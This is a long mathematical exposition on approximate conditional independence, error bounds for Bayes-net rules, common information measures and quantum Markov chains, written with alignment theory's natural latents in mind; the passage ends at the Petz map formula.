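Proofs in alignment theory often start from several graphs that describe the same variables in different ways. In *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) give rules for deriving new graphs from these while tracking the errors. They take the distribution P as given and treat each graph as a claim about it. A directed graph holds to within ε if the divergence from P to its factorisation along the graph is at most ε, the same quantity as in the d-separation bound.

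| Rule | What it allows | Error in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Re-rooting | Start a Markov chain at a different variable | Same as before |
| Joint independence | If each variable is independent of all the others together, treat them all as mutually independent | Sum of the errors |
| Frankenstein | Build a new graph by taking each variable's incoming arrows from any of the original graphs | At most the sum of the errors |
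| Factorisation transfer | If Q factorises along a graph and D(P\|\|Q) ≤ ε, use the graph for P | At most ε |
| Stitching | Join a graph of X and Y to a graph of Y and Z, if X and Z are independent given Y | At most the sum of the three errors |
| Bookkeeping | Replace a graph with any other graph that it implies | No larger than before |

Re-rooting the chain adds no error because P(x₁)P(x₂|x₁) and P(x₂)P(x₁|x₂) both equal P(x₁,x₂). Repeating this step can move the root to any variable in the chain.

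Joint independence resembles the intersection property but has much stronger premises. If each of three dice shares at most 0.01 bits with the other two together, the joint distribution is within 0.03 bits of three independent dice. In the noisy copies example, X shares 0.98 bits with the other two variables together, so the premise error is large and the example does not contradict this result.

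The Frankenstein rule is the most useful for combining evidence from different sources, such as two groups of scientists modelling the same system. In the lawn example, suppose one group finds that the sprinkler needs no incoming arrows, with an error of 0.02 bits, and another finds that the lawn needs no arrow from the umbrella, with an error of 0.01 bits. Each group's graph includes every other possible arrow. Taking the arrows into the sprinkler from the first graph and those into the lawn from the second removes the unnecessary arrows and gives the original graph, with an error of at most 0.03 bits.

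The proof uses the formula for ε, which has one non-negative term for each variable. The new graph's error consists of one term per variable, each copied from one of the old graphs, so it cannot exceed the sum of the old graphs' errors. Counting only the copied terms can give a much tighter bound. If 100 graphs each have an error of 0.01 bits spread evenly over 100 variables, adding their full errors gives a bound of 1 bit, but adding only the copied terms gives 0.01 bits.

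This works only if one order of the variables makes the arrows point forwards in every graph. Otherwise "earlier variables" means different things in different graphs. For example, the graphs A → B and B → A both describe any pair of variables perfectly. If we take A's incoming arrows from A → B and B's from B → A, the combined graph has no arrows, which would imply that every pair of variables is independent. The graphs must also cover the same variables. In the comments on the rules, a reader suggests adding any missing variable to a graph and drawing arrows to it from all the others. This adds no error because it assumes no new independence.

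Factorisation transfer extends the result about the nearest Markov chain to all directed graphs. Among the distributions that factorise along a given graph, the one built from P's conditional distributions is the closest to P. So if any distribution that factorises along the graph is within ε of P, this closest one is too.

Stitching joins models of different parts of a system. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a control system and its environment, which affect each other only through sensors and actuators. The rule requires a shared order, as before, and no variable in the overlap may have parents on both sides. X and Z must also be independent given Y. If X and Z were the same coin flip and Y an unrelated one, graphs with no arrows would be exact for X and Y and for Y and Z, but the stitched graph would be wrong by one bit.

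The bookkeeping rules began as a list of routine steps, such as adding an arrow, merging two nodes or applying d-separation. In October 2024 Wentworth replaced the list with a single theorem. If every distribution that factorises along one graph also factorises along another, then the error of any P on the second graph is at most its error on the first. To prove it, let Q be P's factorisation along the first graph. Q also factorises along the second graph, so factorisation transfer gives the result. Because the theorem has only one premise, moving to a nearby exact distribution does not weaken the bound.

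One of the original bookkeeping rules was wrong, even when its premises hold exactly. It allowed any rearrangement of the arrows within a group of fully linked nodes, as long as this created no loop. In the graph A → B ← C, B and C are such a group. Reversing the arrow between them gives A → B → C, which implies that A and C are independent given B. But if A and C are independent fair coins and B records whether they differ, the original graph holds exactly, and A and C have one bit of mutual information given B. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the rule after readers found the mistake, noting that it is still correct when no arrows enter the group from outside.

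The remaining rules are valid for all distributions, including those with zero probabilities, and all have dimension-free linear bounds. No combination of them can prove intersection, because intersection is false for some distributions with zeros, such as three copies of one coin flip. Its premises correspond to a graph in which X has only W as a parent and another in which X has only Y. The Frankenstein rule can combine these into a graph that uses either parent for X, but not one in which X has no parents, as intersection's conclusion requires.

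A proof that uses only these rules therefore has an error bound, which is the sum of the errors at each step. Wentworth and Lorell write their later theorems about natural latents in the same notation. A proof that uses the intersection property at any step has no such bound, even if every probability is positive.

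## Implications among four variables that admit no linear error bound

Some conditional independence implications hold for every distribution on finitely many values, including those with zero probabilities, but still have no error bound of the form "a constant times the summed premise errors". The smallest examples have four variables. These implications differ from the intersection property, whose lack of an error bound might be explained by its failure for some distributions with zero probabilities.

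### Why Shannon inequalities give a constant

The Shannon inequalities all follow from the non-negativity of conditional mutual information, since H(Y|X) equals I(Y;Y|X). They guarantee a finite error factor for a geometric reason.

The entropies of four variables, one for each non-empty group of them, are the 15 coordinates of a point that represents their joint distribution. Each Shannon inequality confines this point to one side of a flat boundary. 28 of these inequalities imply all the rest, and together they enclose a cone with finitely many flat faces. Each premise adds a further inequality, which says that some conditional mutual information is at most zero. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result in linear programming, a linear inequality that follows from a finite list of others is a sum of non-negative multiples of them. A conclusion that follows from the Shannon inequalities and the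 premises is therefore such a sum, and the multipliers of the premises are the error factors.

A computer can find these multiples by solving a linear program. With ten variables, the program has 11,530 Shannon inequalities in 1,023 unknowns. The factor of (2ⁿ)! mentioned earlier is a worst-case limit on the solutions of all such programs, and a particular implication may need much less. Kenig and Suciu take their example of a factor of 3 from earlier work by Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger:

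H(Z) ≤ I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D|E) + I(A;E) + 3H(Z|A) + 2H(Z|B).

Here A and B each nearly determine Z. If each of the six terms on the right is 0.01 bits before it is multiplied by its coefficient, Z has at most 0.09 bits of entropy. The inequality fails if either the coefficient 3 or the coefficient 2 is any smaller.

Some kinds of premises guarantee small factors. A functional dependency is a statement that X determines Y, and its error is H(Y|X). In a table of addresses, for example, if the postcode leaves 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the city, and the city leaves 0.03 bits about the region, then the postcode leaves at most 0.05 bits about the region. Kenig and Suciu prove that the conclusion's error is at most the sum of the premises' errors whenever the conclusion is a functional dependency and every premise is either a functional dependency or a saturated independence (one that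 mentions every variable). If the conclusion is an independence instead, their factor is n²/4, which Kenig improved for saturated premises.

Implications from such premises are also easy to check. If one is false, it fails for some distribution with only two outcomes, each of probability one half. With four variables there are 15 cases to try, one for each set of variables on which the two outcomes can differ.

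### A true implication with no constant

With three variables or fewer, the Shannon inequalities are the only linear constraints on entropies, so the argument from Farkas' lemma covers every case. With four variables there are others. Kenig and Suciu adapt an example from Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*, which builds on work by the mathematician František Matúš. It has four premises:

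- C and D are independent given A.
- C and D are independent given B.
- A and B are independent.
- B and C are independent given D.

The conclusion is that C and D are independent.

The picture of dots and connections from the intersection property gives a short proof, now with dots for the values of B and D. Let W be the connected piece of the picture that contains their values, so B and D each determine W. The second and fourth premises make the conditional distribution of C the same at both ends of every connection, so C depends on B and D only through W. A is independent of W because it is independent of B, and C is independent of W given A because it is independent of D given A. By the chain rule, I(C;W) ≤ I(A;W) + I(C;W|A) = 0, so C is independent of W and therefore of D.

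To see how this fails to carry over to small errors, let B be a fair coin and let A be 1 when a machine has a fault, which happens with probability 2ε independently of B. Without a fault, D equals B and C is 0. During a fault, D is 0, and C is 1 exactly when B is 0.

| Machine | B | D | C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working (A = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 − ε |
| Working (A = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 − ε |
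| Faulty (A = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | ε |
| Faulty (A = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | ε |

Once A is known, either C or D is constant, and the same is true once B is known. The first three premises therefore hold exactly, and only the last one fails.

| ε | Summed premise errors (bits) | Error in the conclusion, I(C;D) (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0290 | 0.0790 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.000289 | 0.00978 | 34 |
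| 0.001 | 0.00000289 | 0.000998 | 346 |

C and D are never both 1. D is 1 nearly half the time, so seeing C = 1 gives about one bit of information about D. C is 1 with probability ε, so I(C;D) is about ε. When D is 0, B and C are also never both 1, but each is then 1 with probability only about 2ε. Two independent events this rare would coincide with probability about 4ε², so ruling out the coincidence hardly changes the distribution. The premise error is about 2.9ε². The ratio of I(C;D) to this error is therefore about 0.35/ε, which exceeds any constant as ε approaches 0.

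The proof that uses W fails because of the last row of the distribution. When ε = 0, B and D are always equal, so the picture has two pieces and W is a full bit. When ε > 0, the combination B = 1, D = 0 can occur, and however rare it is, it joins the two pieces and makes W constant.

### The bound that holds instead

Matúš proved an infinite family of inequalities, one for each whole number k ≥ 1. Kenig and Suciu derive this version for the four variables here:

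I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + ((k+3)/2) I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + ((k+1)/2) I(B;C|D) + (1/k) I(B;D|C).

Every term on the right except the last is a multiple of a premise error. If the premises hold exactly, I(C;D) is at most I(B;D|C)/k for every k, so I(C;D) is zero. If they hold only approximately, a larger k shrinks the last term but increases the multiples of the premise errors.

Suppose the premise errors add up to δ and I(B;D|C) is at most m bits. The best choice of k is near √(2m/δ), which gives a bound of about √(2mδ) + 1.5δ. For small δ, this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to √δ, and no bound can shrink faster in general, because in the machine example the conclusion's error is about 0.59√δ. If B is a yes-or-no variable, m is at most 1, and a total premise error of 0.0001 bits limits the conclusion's error to about 0.014 bits. If B and D are batches of 1,000 coin flips, m can be as large as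 1,000, and the same premise error limits the conclusion's error only to about 0.45 bits.

At k = 1, the inequality is the first unconditional non-Shannon inequality, which Zhen Zhang and Raymond Yeung published in 1998. It implies that adding a fifth premise, that B and D are independent given C, would restore a linear bound with a factor of 2. The exact theorem doesn't need this premise, and the premise is far from true in the machine example, where I(B;D|C) is 0.92 bits at ε = 0.01.

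Kenig and Suciu generalise the pattern. A list of 15 numbers is entropic if some distribution of four variables has exactly those entropies, and almost entropic if distributions can come arbitrarily close to it. The same definitions apply to any number of variables. If an exact implication holds at every almost entropic point, including those that no distribution attains, it satisfies the substitute bound described earlier, in which the conclusion's error is at most λ times the summed premise errors plus t times the joint entropy, for every t > 0. The factor λ depends on t and on the implication, but not on the distribution. In Matúš's inequality, t is 1/k and λ is (k+3)/2. The general theorem gives no formula for λ, and therefore no rate.

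The three-dimensional cone of points with x₁ ≥ 0, x₃ ≥ 0 and x₁x₃ ≥ x₂² shows why the extra term appears. If x₁ is zero, x₂ must be zero too, but otherwise x₂ can be as large as √(x₁x₃), which no constant multiple of x₁ can bound throughout the cone. In this example, x₁ is like the premise error, x₂ the conclusion's error and x₃ the total entropy. The cone's boundary is curved, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it. Matúš proved that no finite list describes the almost entropic points of four or more variables either, so Farkas' lemma no longer guarantees a constant for a linear error bound.

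The condition on almost entropic points is necessary. Every almost entropic point is a limit of entropic points, so a bound that holds for all distributions also holds at these limits. If the premises hold exactly at one of them, letting t go to zero shows that the conclusion does too.

### Inequalities that fail at the limits

Zhang and Yeung had found a stranger result in 1997. If A and B are independent, and also independent given C, then

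I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B).

This implication concludes with an inequality rather than an independence, but we can still ask whether it has a linear error bound. Such a bound would add λ₁I(A;B) + λ₂I(A;B|C) to the right-hand side and hold for every distribution. Kaced and Romashchenko prove that no constants λ₁ and λ₂ make this true. They call such results "essentially conditional", meaning that they hold when the constraints are exact but can't be obtained from any unconditional linear inequality by setting the constraint terms to zero.

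*On the Non-robustness of Essentially Conditional Information Inequalities* (Kaced and Romashchenko, 2012) also contains their clearest counterexample, which uses geometry on a finite grid. Coordinates are remainders after division by an odd prime q. Let C be a random non-vertical line, and let A and B be two points chosen independently on it. Let D be a random parabola that meets the line at exactly those points, or is tangent to it at that point if A and B coincide.

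The points are independent given the line, so I(A;B|C) = 0. Given either point, the line gives no further information about the parabola, so both terms on the right of Zhang and Yeung's inequality are zero. But only about half of all lines meet a given parabola, so I(C;D) = 1 − 1/q bits. The only constraint violated is I(A;B) = 0. I(A;B) is instead log₂(q)/q bits, mainly because the points coincide with probability 1/q.

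| q | Possible values of A | Constraint error, I(A;B) (bits) | Violation of the conclusion (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 121 | 0.314 | 0.909 |
| 101 | 10,201 | 0.066 | 0.990 |
| 1,009 | 1,018,081 | 0.0099 | 0.999 |

The example also breaks a related inequality, whose proof shows why it is fragile. If A and B are independent given C, and together determine C, then I(C;D) is at most I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + I(A;B). To prove this, Kaced and Romashchenko redraw A and B so that they are independent given C and D, leaving the distributions of (A, C, D) and (B, C, D) unchanged. When the constraints are exact, the new A and B still determine C, and the result then follows from Shannon inequalities.

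On the grid, A and B nearly determine the line, because two different points fix it and A and B coincide with probability only 1/q. After the redraw, each is chosen independently from the two points where the line meets the parabola, so they coincide about half the time. When they do, they leave log₂ q bits of uncertainty about the line.

Both inequalities also fail at some almost entropic points. For the 1997 inequality, Kaced and Romashchenko fix a large q and take m independent copies of the whole system. They then replace the list of A points with a compressed version that keeps only the information missing from the list of B points. The Slepian–Wolf theorem on data compression guarantees a version that is almost independent of the B points, and the replacement changes each entropy by at most about m log₂(q)/q bits.

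Dividing every entropy by m gives the final point. To do this with real distributions, one can run the system with probability 1/m and otherwise set all four variables to a blank. As m grows, the entropies approach a limit at which A and B are exactly independent, both unconditionally and given C. At that limit, I(C;D) is still close to one bit, but I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) is close to zero.

This is consistent with both the bound with the extra entropy term and the compactness argument. The bound applies only to implications that hold at every almost entropic point, and the compactness argument requires a fixed number of values. In the grid example the number of values grows with q, and in the limiting construction it grows with m, even though the total entropy stays bounded.

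| Result | Linear bound for all distributions? | Error vanishes if total entropy is bounded? | Error vanishes if the number of values is fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any implication with a Shannon proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenig and Suciu's four-variable implication | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and Yeung's 1997 inequality | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column may have little practical use. When A has about a million values, as in the grid with q = 1,009, the 1997 inequality can fail by almost one bit even when its constraints hold to within 0.01 bits. Kaced and Romashchenko list several other essentially conditional inequalities that hold at the limits, and they leave the question open for one due to Matúš.

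### No algorithm can settle every case

No program can take every list of independences, decide whether it implies another, and return the best error bound. In the 1980s Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz conjectured that a finite set of axioms generates every valid implication, but Milan Studený later refuted this. Li (2022), in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication*, then proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an implication holds for all variables with finitely many values. Kühne and Yashfe (2022) independently proved the same result in *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids*.

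Both proofs encode algebra in independence conditions. If three variables are pairwise independent and any two determine the third, all three must be uniform over the same number of values, like two random remainders and their sum. Li links seven variables in this way to make their values behave like the elements of a group under addition, then uses further variables to represent operations on that group. Deciding whether an independence follows then amounts to deciding whether one equation between strings of symbols follows from others in every finite algebraic system of a certain kind, which was already known to be undecidable. Kühne and Yashfe's proof uses equations in finite groups.

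*On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (2024) explains that the problem is decidable if the number of values each variable can take is bounded, because independences are then polynomial equations in the probabilities. Trying larger and larger bounds will eventually expose any false implication, but the search never ends for a true one. No computable formula can give a bound at which it is safe to stop, because such a formula would make the problem decidable in general.

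Yashfe (2025) proved in *On the recognition problem for limits of entropy functions* that no algorithm can tell whether a given list of whole numbers is almost entropic, and that approximate implication is therefore undecidable too. The linear program for Shannon inequalities is still useful because, when it succeeds, it returns a proof and an error factor. When it fails, the implication may be false, true with a linear bound that takes other inequalities to prove, or true with no linear bound. A researcher can add known non-Shannon inequalities and try again, but no general procedure can tell these cases apart.

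The limit also applies to combining graphs. The d-separation rule finds every independence that a single directed graph implies, but *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (2024) shows that no algorithm does the same for two graphs that describe the same variables. If a finite list of rules could derive everything two graphs jointly imply, running those rules alongside the search for counterexamples would give such an algorithm, because one of the two would always finish. So no such list exists, and Wentworth and Lorell's rules for combining graphs must miss some valid conclusions however many new rules they add.

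## Exact common information vanishes under the smallest noise

The proofs for the intersection property and for Kenig and Suciu's four-variable implication sorted pairs of values into connected pieces. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner used the same pieces to measure what two variables have in common. Their measure drops to zero if the variables disagree even once in a million times.

### The common part of two variables

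Suppose a dealer flips a fair coin to choose red or black, then deals Alice a random card X and Bob a random card Y of that colour from separate decks. Each can tell the colour from their own card, but they can't be sure of agreeing on anything else, because the two cards are independent given the colour. The colour is the Gács–Körner common part of X and Y, the most informative variable that Alice can compute from X alone and Bob can compute from Y alone.

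In general, the common part W comes from the picture of dots and connections used for the intersection property, drawn for the values of X and Y. W is the label of the connected piece that contains the actual values. Alice and Bob can both compute W because either value identifies the piece. They can't both compute anything more detailed, because if f(X) always equals g(Y), then f and g agree across every connection and are therefore constant on each piece.

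The Gács–Körner common information K(X;Y) is the entropy of W. Boege also describes it as the largest H(G) for which H(G|X) and H(G|Y) are both exactly zero.

In the card game, K and the mutual information are both 1 bit. Suppose the dealer mistakenly gives Bob a card of the other colour one time in a hundred. Every card can then occur with every other, so the picture is in one piece and K is zero. The two colours are now the noisy bit pair with q = 0.01, so the mutual information is still 0.919 bits. Even a flip probability of one in a billion would make K zero.

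Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, note that outside degenerate cases, K is zero for most pairs of variables, including correlated Gaussian variables. K never exceeds the mutual information, and the two are equal only if X and Y are independent within each connected piece, as in the card example before the dealer started making mistakes.

### Alice and Bob cannot agree on even one bit

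Gács and Körner proved that Alice and Bob can't extract more common bits per deal by averaging out the dealer's slips over many deals. The rate is still K even if a small error is allowed, although a thousand independent deals share 919 bits of mutual information. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) replaces the difficult original argument with one about two pages long.

In 1975, Hans Witsenhausen proved that agreement on one bit from a million deals is impossible, which a rate of zero alone doesn't rule out. *On Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (Kamath and Anantharam, 2015) explains the proof, which uses maximal correlation, the highest correlation between a numerical function of X and a numerical function of Y. For the noisy bit pair, the maximal correlation is 1 − 2q, or 0.98 when q = 0.01.

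Alice and Bob can't raise the maximal correlation by processing their own data. Collecting more deals doesn't help, because the maximal correlation of several independent pairs equals the largest maximal correlation of any one pair. If each of them outputs a fair bit and the bits disagree with probability β, the correlation between the bits is 1 − 2β. This can't exceed the maximal correlation, 1 − 2q, so β is at least q. When the dealer slips 1% of the time, Alice and Bob disagree at least 1% of the time, however many deals they use. They can achieve 1% by each reporting the colour of their first card.

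A high maximal correlation also guarantees that two people can produce fair bits that usually agree. According to *Decidability of Non-Interactive Simulation of Joint Distributions* (2016), Witsenhausen showed that from any pair with maximal correlation ρ, they can produce fair bits with correlation 1 − (2/π) arccos ρ. For ρ = 0.98, the bits disagree about 6.4% of the time.

Maximal correlation equals 1 exactly when K is positive, so even a rare event can raise it to 1. Suppose X and Y are independent, except that one time in a million both show a special symbol. K is then only about 0.00002 bits, but the maximal correlation is 1. If Alice sees X and Bob sees Y, then with enough independent draws they can agree on a nearly fair bit, for example by checking whether the symbol first appeared on an odd or an even draw.

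### Wyner's common information

In 1975 Aaron Wyner proposed a different measure, based on mediators. Wyner's common information is

C(X;Y) = min I(XY;V), over all V such that X and Y are independent given V.

Suppose Alice and Bob want to generate many copies of the pair (X, Y), with Alice producing X and Bob producing Y. They share random bits but cannot otherwise communicate. Yu and Tan explain that C is the number of shared bits they need per copy. K is the number of shared bits they can extract from each copy, and the mutual information always lies between K and C.

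For the noisy bit pair, the best mediator is a hidden fair coin of which X and Y are independent noisy copies. Each is wrong with probability a, where 2a(1 − a) = q, and Wyner's formula gives

C = 1 + h(q) − 2h(a).

At q = 0.01, a is about 0.005.

| Flip probability q | Gács–Körner K (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
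| 0.01 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

Unlike K, C changes gradually. Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014) state in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* that C is uniformly continuous when the number of values is fixed. To see why it can't jump upwards, suppose a small change leaves every pair of values with at least 99% of its old probability. We can then produce the new distribution by using the old mediator 99% of the time and revealing both values the rest of the time, which adds little information. A compactness argument rules out a sudden drop.

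Although C is continuous, the amount that a small change in the distribution can move it grows with the number of values X and Y can take. If X and Y are independent and uniform over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ values, C is zero. If we then set Y equal to X with probability 0.01, the distribution moves by at most 0.01 in total variation, but the mutual information rises to at least 9.9 bits, and C is at least as large.

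Wyner's measure also shows how close a pair comes to having a common part. If V is an exact mediator, the chain rule gives

I(XY;V) − I(X;Y) = I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X).

The right-hand side is zero when either variable alone gives as much information about V as both together, so it measures how far V is from being a redund. Since C uses the best mediator, C − I(X;Y) is the smallest value the right-hand side can take for any mediator. For the noisy bit pair at q = 0.01, it is 0.070 bits. The hidden coin explains all of the dependence between X and Y, and either one alone gives almost as much information about the coin as both together, even though K is zero. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are variables that approximately meet both conditions.

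### The double Markov property

A second characterisation of the common part W matters more for proofs. If Λ is independent of X given Y, and of Y given X, then Λ depends on the pair (X, Y) only through W, that is, I(Λ;XY|W) = 0. Boege reports that information theorists call this the double Markov property, after an exercise in a textbook by Csiszár and Körner.

The proof follows the one for the intersection property. If x and y can occur together, the premises imply P(λ|x) = P(λ|y), so the conditional distribution of Λ is the same throughout each connected piece. Λ is therefore independent of the pair (X, Y) given the piece.

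In the original card game, Λ could be the report of a witness who names the colour correctly 90% of the time. It couldn't be a report of whether Alice holds an ace, because Bob's card doesn't reveal that. The intersection property is the special case in which the picture has only one piece, so W is constant and Λ is independent of X and Y together.

The noisy bit pair rules out an approximate version that bounds I(Λ;XY|W) by a constant times I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X). If Λ is X, then I(Λ;Y|X) is zero and I(Λ;X|Y) is h(q), which is 0.081 bits at q = 0.01. W is constant, so the conclusion fails by the full entropy of X, 1 bit. At q = 0.001 the premises fail by only 0.011 bits in total, but the conclusion still fails by 1 bit.

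The compactness argument does not guarantee even slow convergence here, although the double Markov property holds for all distributions on finite sets, including those with zero probabilities. The argument requires the error in the conclusion to be a continuous function of the distribution, and it is not, because the conclusion involves W. At q = 0, W equals X and the conclusion holds exactly, but for any q above zero W is constant.

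One linear bound does hold if we drop W and add the mutual information:

I(Λ;XY) ≤ I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(X;Y).

The inequality holds because the left-hand side equals I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y), and the second term is at most I(ΛX;Y), which equals I(X;Y) + I(Λ;Y|X). The bound has constant 1 and does not depend on dimension, but it is useful only when X and Y are nearly independent. For the noisy bit pair with Λ = X, the right-hand side is 0.081 + 0 + 0.919, exactly the 1 bit on the left, so the mutual information term can't be reduced.

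Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, finds the same obstacle in algorithmic information theory, where the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If the value of a function depends only weakly on each of its two arguments, it depends only weakly on both together, up to the mutual information of the arguments. A bound without the mutual information term also exists, but even the best such bound grows faster than any computable function.

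### Does an approximate common part always exist?

To be useful for real data, a common part would have to tolerate a little noise. In the card game with slips, the colour of Alice's card is an obvious candidate. Bob's card determines it to within 0.081 bits, and it contains all the information the two cards share. Wentworth and Lorell's *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025) asks whether a similar common part always exists, and offers $500 for a proof.

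In their terms, Γ is a redund over X and Y to within ε if I(Γ;X|Y) and I(Γ;Y|X) are both at most ε. They wanted a proof that for any X and Y there is a maximal redund Ω with these properties:

- Ω is itself an approximate redund, so I(Ω;X|Y) and I(Ω;Y|X) are small.
- Ω captures nearly everything that any other redund Γ tells us about X and Y, so I(XY;Γ|Ω) is small for every Γ that is a redund to within ε.
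- X and Y together nearly determine Ω, so H(Ω|XY) is small.

"Small" here means at most a small constant times ε, such as 2ε or 3ε, no matter how many values the variables have. When ε is zero, the common part meets all three conditions exactly, by the double Markov property.

Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to simplify the numerical computation of natural latents. It would also have answered the question behind a separate $500 bounty, which was whether a noisy natural latent can always be replaced by a deterministic one. In August 2025 they edited the post to say they had claimed that bounty themselves with the proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. That proof contained an error, but Lorell has since published a computer-checked proof of the same result. Neither proof resolves the stronger question about maximal redunds.

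The answer to the question as they posed it is no. A reply to the post sketches a counterexample made of many independent copies of the noisy bit pair. Let X be the list of first bits and Y the list of second bits. Each bit Xᵢ is a redund to within h(q), which is 0.081 bits at q = 0.01. A maximal redund must contain nearly all the information in every Xᵢ. But each Xᵢ contains a little information that Y lacks, and with enough copies the total should exceed any fixed error bound.

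The reply leaves one gap. Perhaps some clever Ω could keep the shared information while discarding almost all of what is private to X. Csirmaz supplies what is needed to exclude this. For any variable Z, consider the three numbers I(X;Z|Y), I(Y;Z|X) and I(X;Y|Z). Csirmaz's proof relies on the following facts about them:

1. Take the three numbers that any Z gives for n independent copies of a pair, and divide each by n. Some Z for a single pair gives three numbers that are each no larger than these.
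2. For a single pair, the set of all combinations of the three numbers that some Z gives is closed and bounded.
3. If the picture of possible values is in one piece and the first two numbers are exactly zero, the third equals the full mutual information. This follows from the double Markov property.

If Ω is allowed a fixed redundancy error, say 1 bit in each direction, the error per copy is at most 1/n, which tends to zero as the number of copies n grows. By the three facts, the mutual information between X and Y given Ω must then approach at least 0.919 bits per copy. Knowing Ω therefore still leaves, on average, nearly 0.919 bits of uncertainty about each Xᵢ. For at least one of these redunds, the remaining uncertainty is about that large, which is 11 times the redund's own error of 0.081 bits. At q = 0.0001 the factor is 678, and it grows without limit as q shrinks, so no constant multiple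 of the error bounds the uncertainty.

Another reader later found a simpler counterexample. Let X be a random string of n bits, and let Y be a copy of X that is blank with probability ε. Each bit of X is a redund to within ε, because Y fails to reveal it only when Y is blank. Suppose Ω meets the conditions with an error of at most 3ε. Then Ω must nearly determine every bit. Ω also can't depend much on whether Y is blank, because it can give someone who knows X at most 3ε bits of information about that. So Ω must still carry some information about every bit when Y is blank, and all of that information counts towards the redundancy error. With ε = 0.001 and n = 200, the total already exceeds 3ε.

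Neither argument uses the requirement that X and Y nearly determine Ω, so allowing a noisier Ω would not make the conjecture true. Both combine many redunds whose individual errors are small, while the allowed error for Ω stays fixed. One fix, proposed in the sketch with noisy bits, is to judge a redund by the fraction of its entropy that is shared. By that measure, all the Xᵢ together score 0.919, the same as any one of them. In the erasure example, the whole string also scores as well as a single bit. This version of the conjecture has no proof so far. The original post still offers the $500 and has not been edited in response to either counterexample.

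## Quantum Markov chains and recovery maps

If a classical triple has small conditional mutual information I(A;C|B), it is close to an exact Markov chain, and an operation on B alone can rebuild C with little error. When I(A;C|B) is small in a quantum system, an operation on B alone can still rebuild C, with nearly the same constants, even though the state may be far from every exact Markov chain.

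### States, entropy and fidelity

The state of a quantum system with d levels is a d × d matrix of complex numbers called its density matrix. Its eigenvalues are non-negative and add to 1, so they form a probability distribution. A diagonal density matrix is an ordinary distribution over d values, with the probabilities along the diagonal. Non-zero entries off the diagonal describe superpositions.

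A qubit is a quantum system with two levels. Suppose one qubit has a density matrix with rows (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), and another has rows (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2). Measuring which level either qubit is in gives each level with probability 1/2. But the first matrix has eigenvalues 1/2 and 1/2, while the second has eigenvalues 1 and 0. The second qubit is in an equal superposition of its two levels, and a different measurement on it has an outcome that can be predicted with certainty. Physicists call a state pure if its density matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue.

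In a joint density matrix for systems A and B, each row and column carries a pair of labels. To find the state of A alone, one adds up the entries in which B's two labels match:

ρ_A(a, a′) = Σ_b ρ_AB(ab, a′b).

This is the partial trace. It corresponds to summing a joint distribution over a variable that one ignores.

The von Neumann entropy H(ρ) is the ordinary entropy of the eigenvalues of ρ. Two qubits in an equal superposition of 00 and 11 are in a pure state, so their joint entropy is zero. But each qubit alone has the density matrix with rows (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), which has an entropy of 1 bit. A pair of classical variables always has at least as much entropy as either variable alone. A joint state is separable if it is a mixture of states in which the qubits are independent, and entangled otherwise. The two qubits in this example are entangled.

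A quantum system B has no value to condition on, so the definition of conditional mutual information uses entropies:

I(A;C|B) = H(AB) + H(BC) − H(B) − H(ABC).

The conditional mutual information I(A:C|B) is S(AB) + S(BC) − S(B) − S(ABC), where S is entropy. For classical variables, it equals the mutual information between A and C given B, averaged over the values of B. Fawzi and Renner note that, for quantum systems, even its non-negativity is a highly non-trivial theorem. Three copies of one fair coin flip give 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Three qubits in an equal superposition of 000 and 111 have the same pairwise states as the coin copies, but their joint state is pure and so has zero entropy, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

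The fidelity F(ρ, σ) of two states is the sum of the singular values of √ρ√σ, though some papers define it as the square of this sum. It is 1 if the states are equal and 0 if some measurement distinguishes them perfectly. For classical distributions, F is Σ √(p(x)q(x)), which is 0.995 for a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time. The trace distance is the quantum form of total variation. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two states give to the same measurement outcome, and it is at most √(1 − F²). For the two coins, the trace distance is 0.1 and this bound is 0.1005.

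### The exact theorem

A joint state of A, B and C is a quantum Markov chain if it meets any one of three equivalent conditions:

1. I(A;C|B) = 0.
2. Some physical operation on B alone turns the state of A and B into the full state of A, B and C.
3. B splits into blocks, and within each block into a left part that is correlated only with A and a right part that is correlated only with C.

For the second condition, the mathematician Dénes Petz found an operation that always works if any does. It is now known as the Petz map:

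X → ρ_BC^(1/2) (ρ_B^(−1/2) X ρ_B^(−1/2) ⊗ 1_C) ρ_BC^(1/2).

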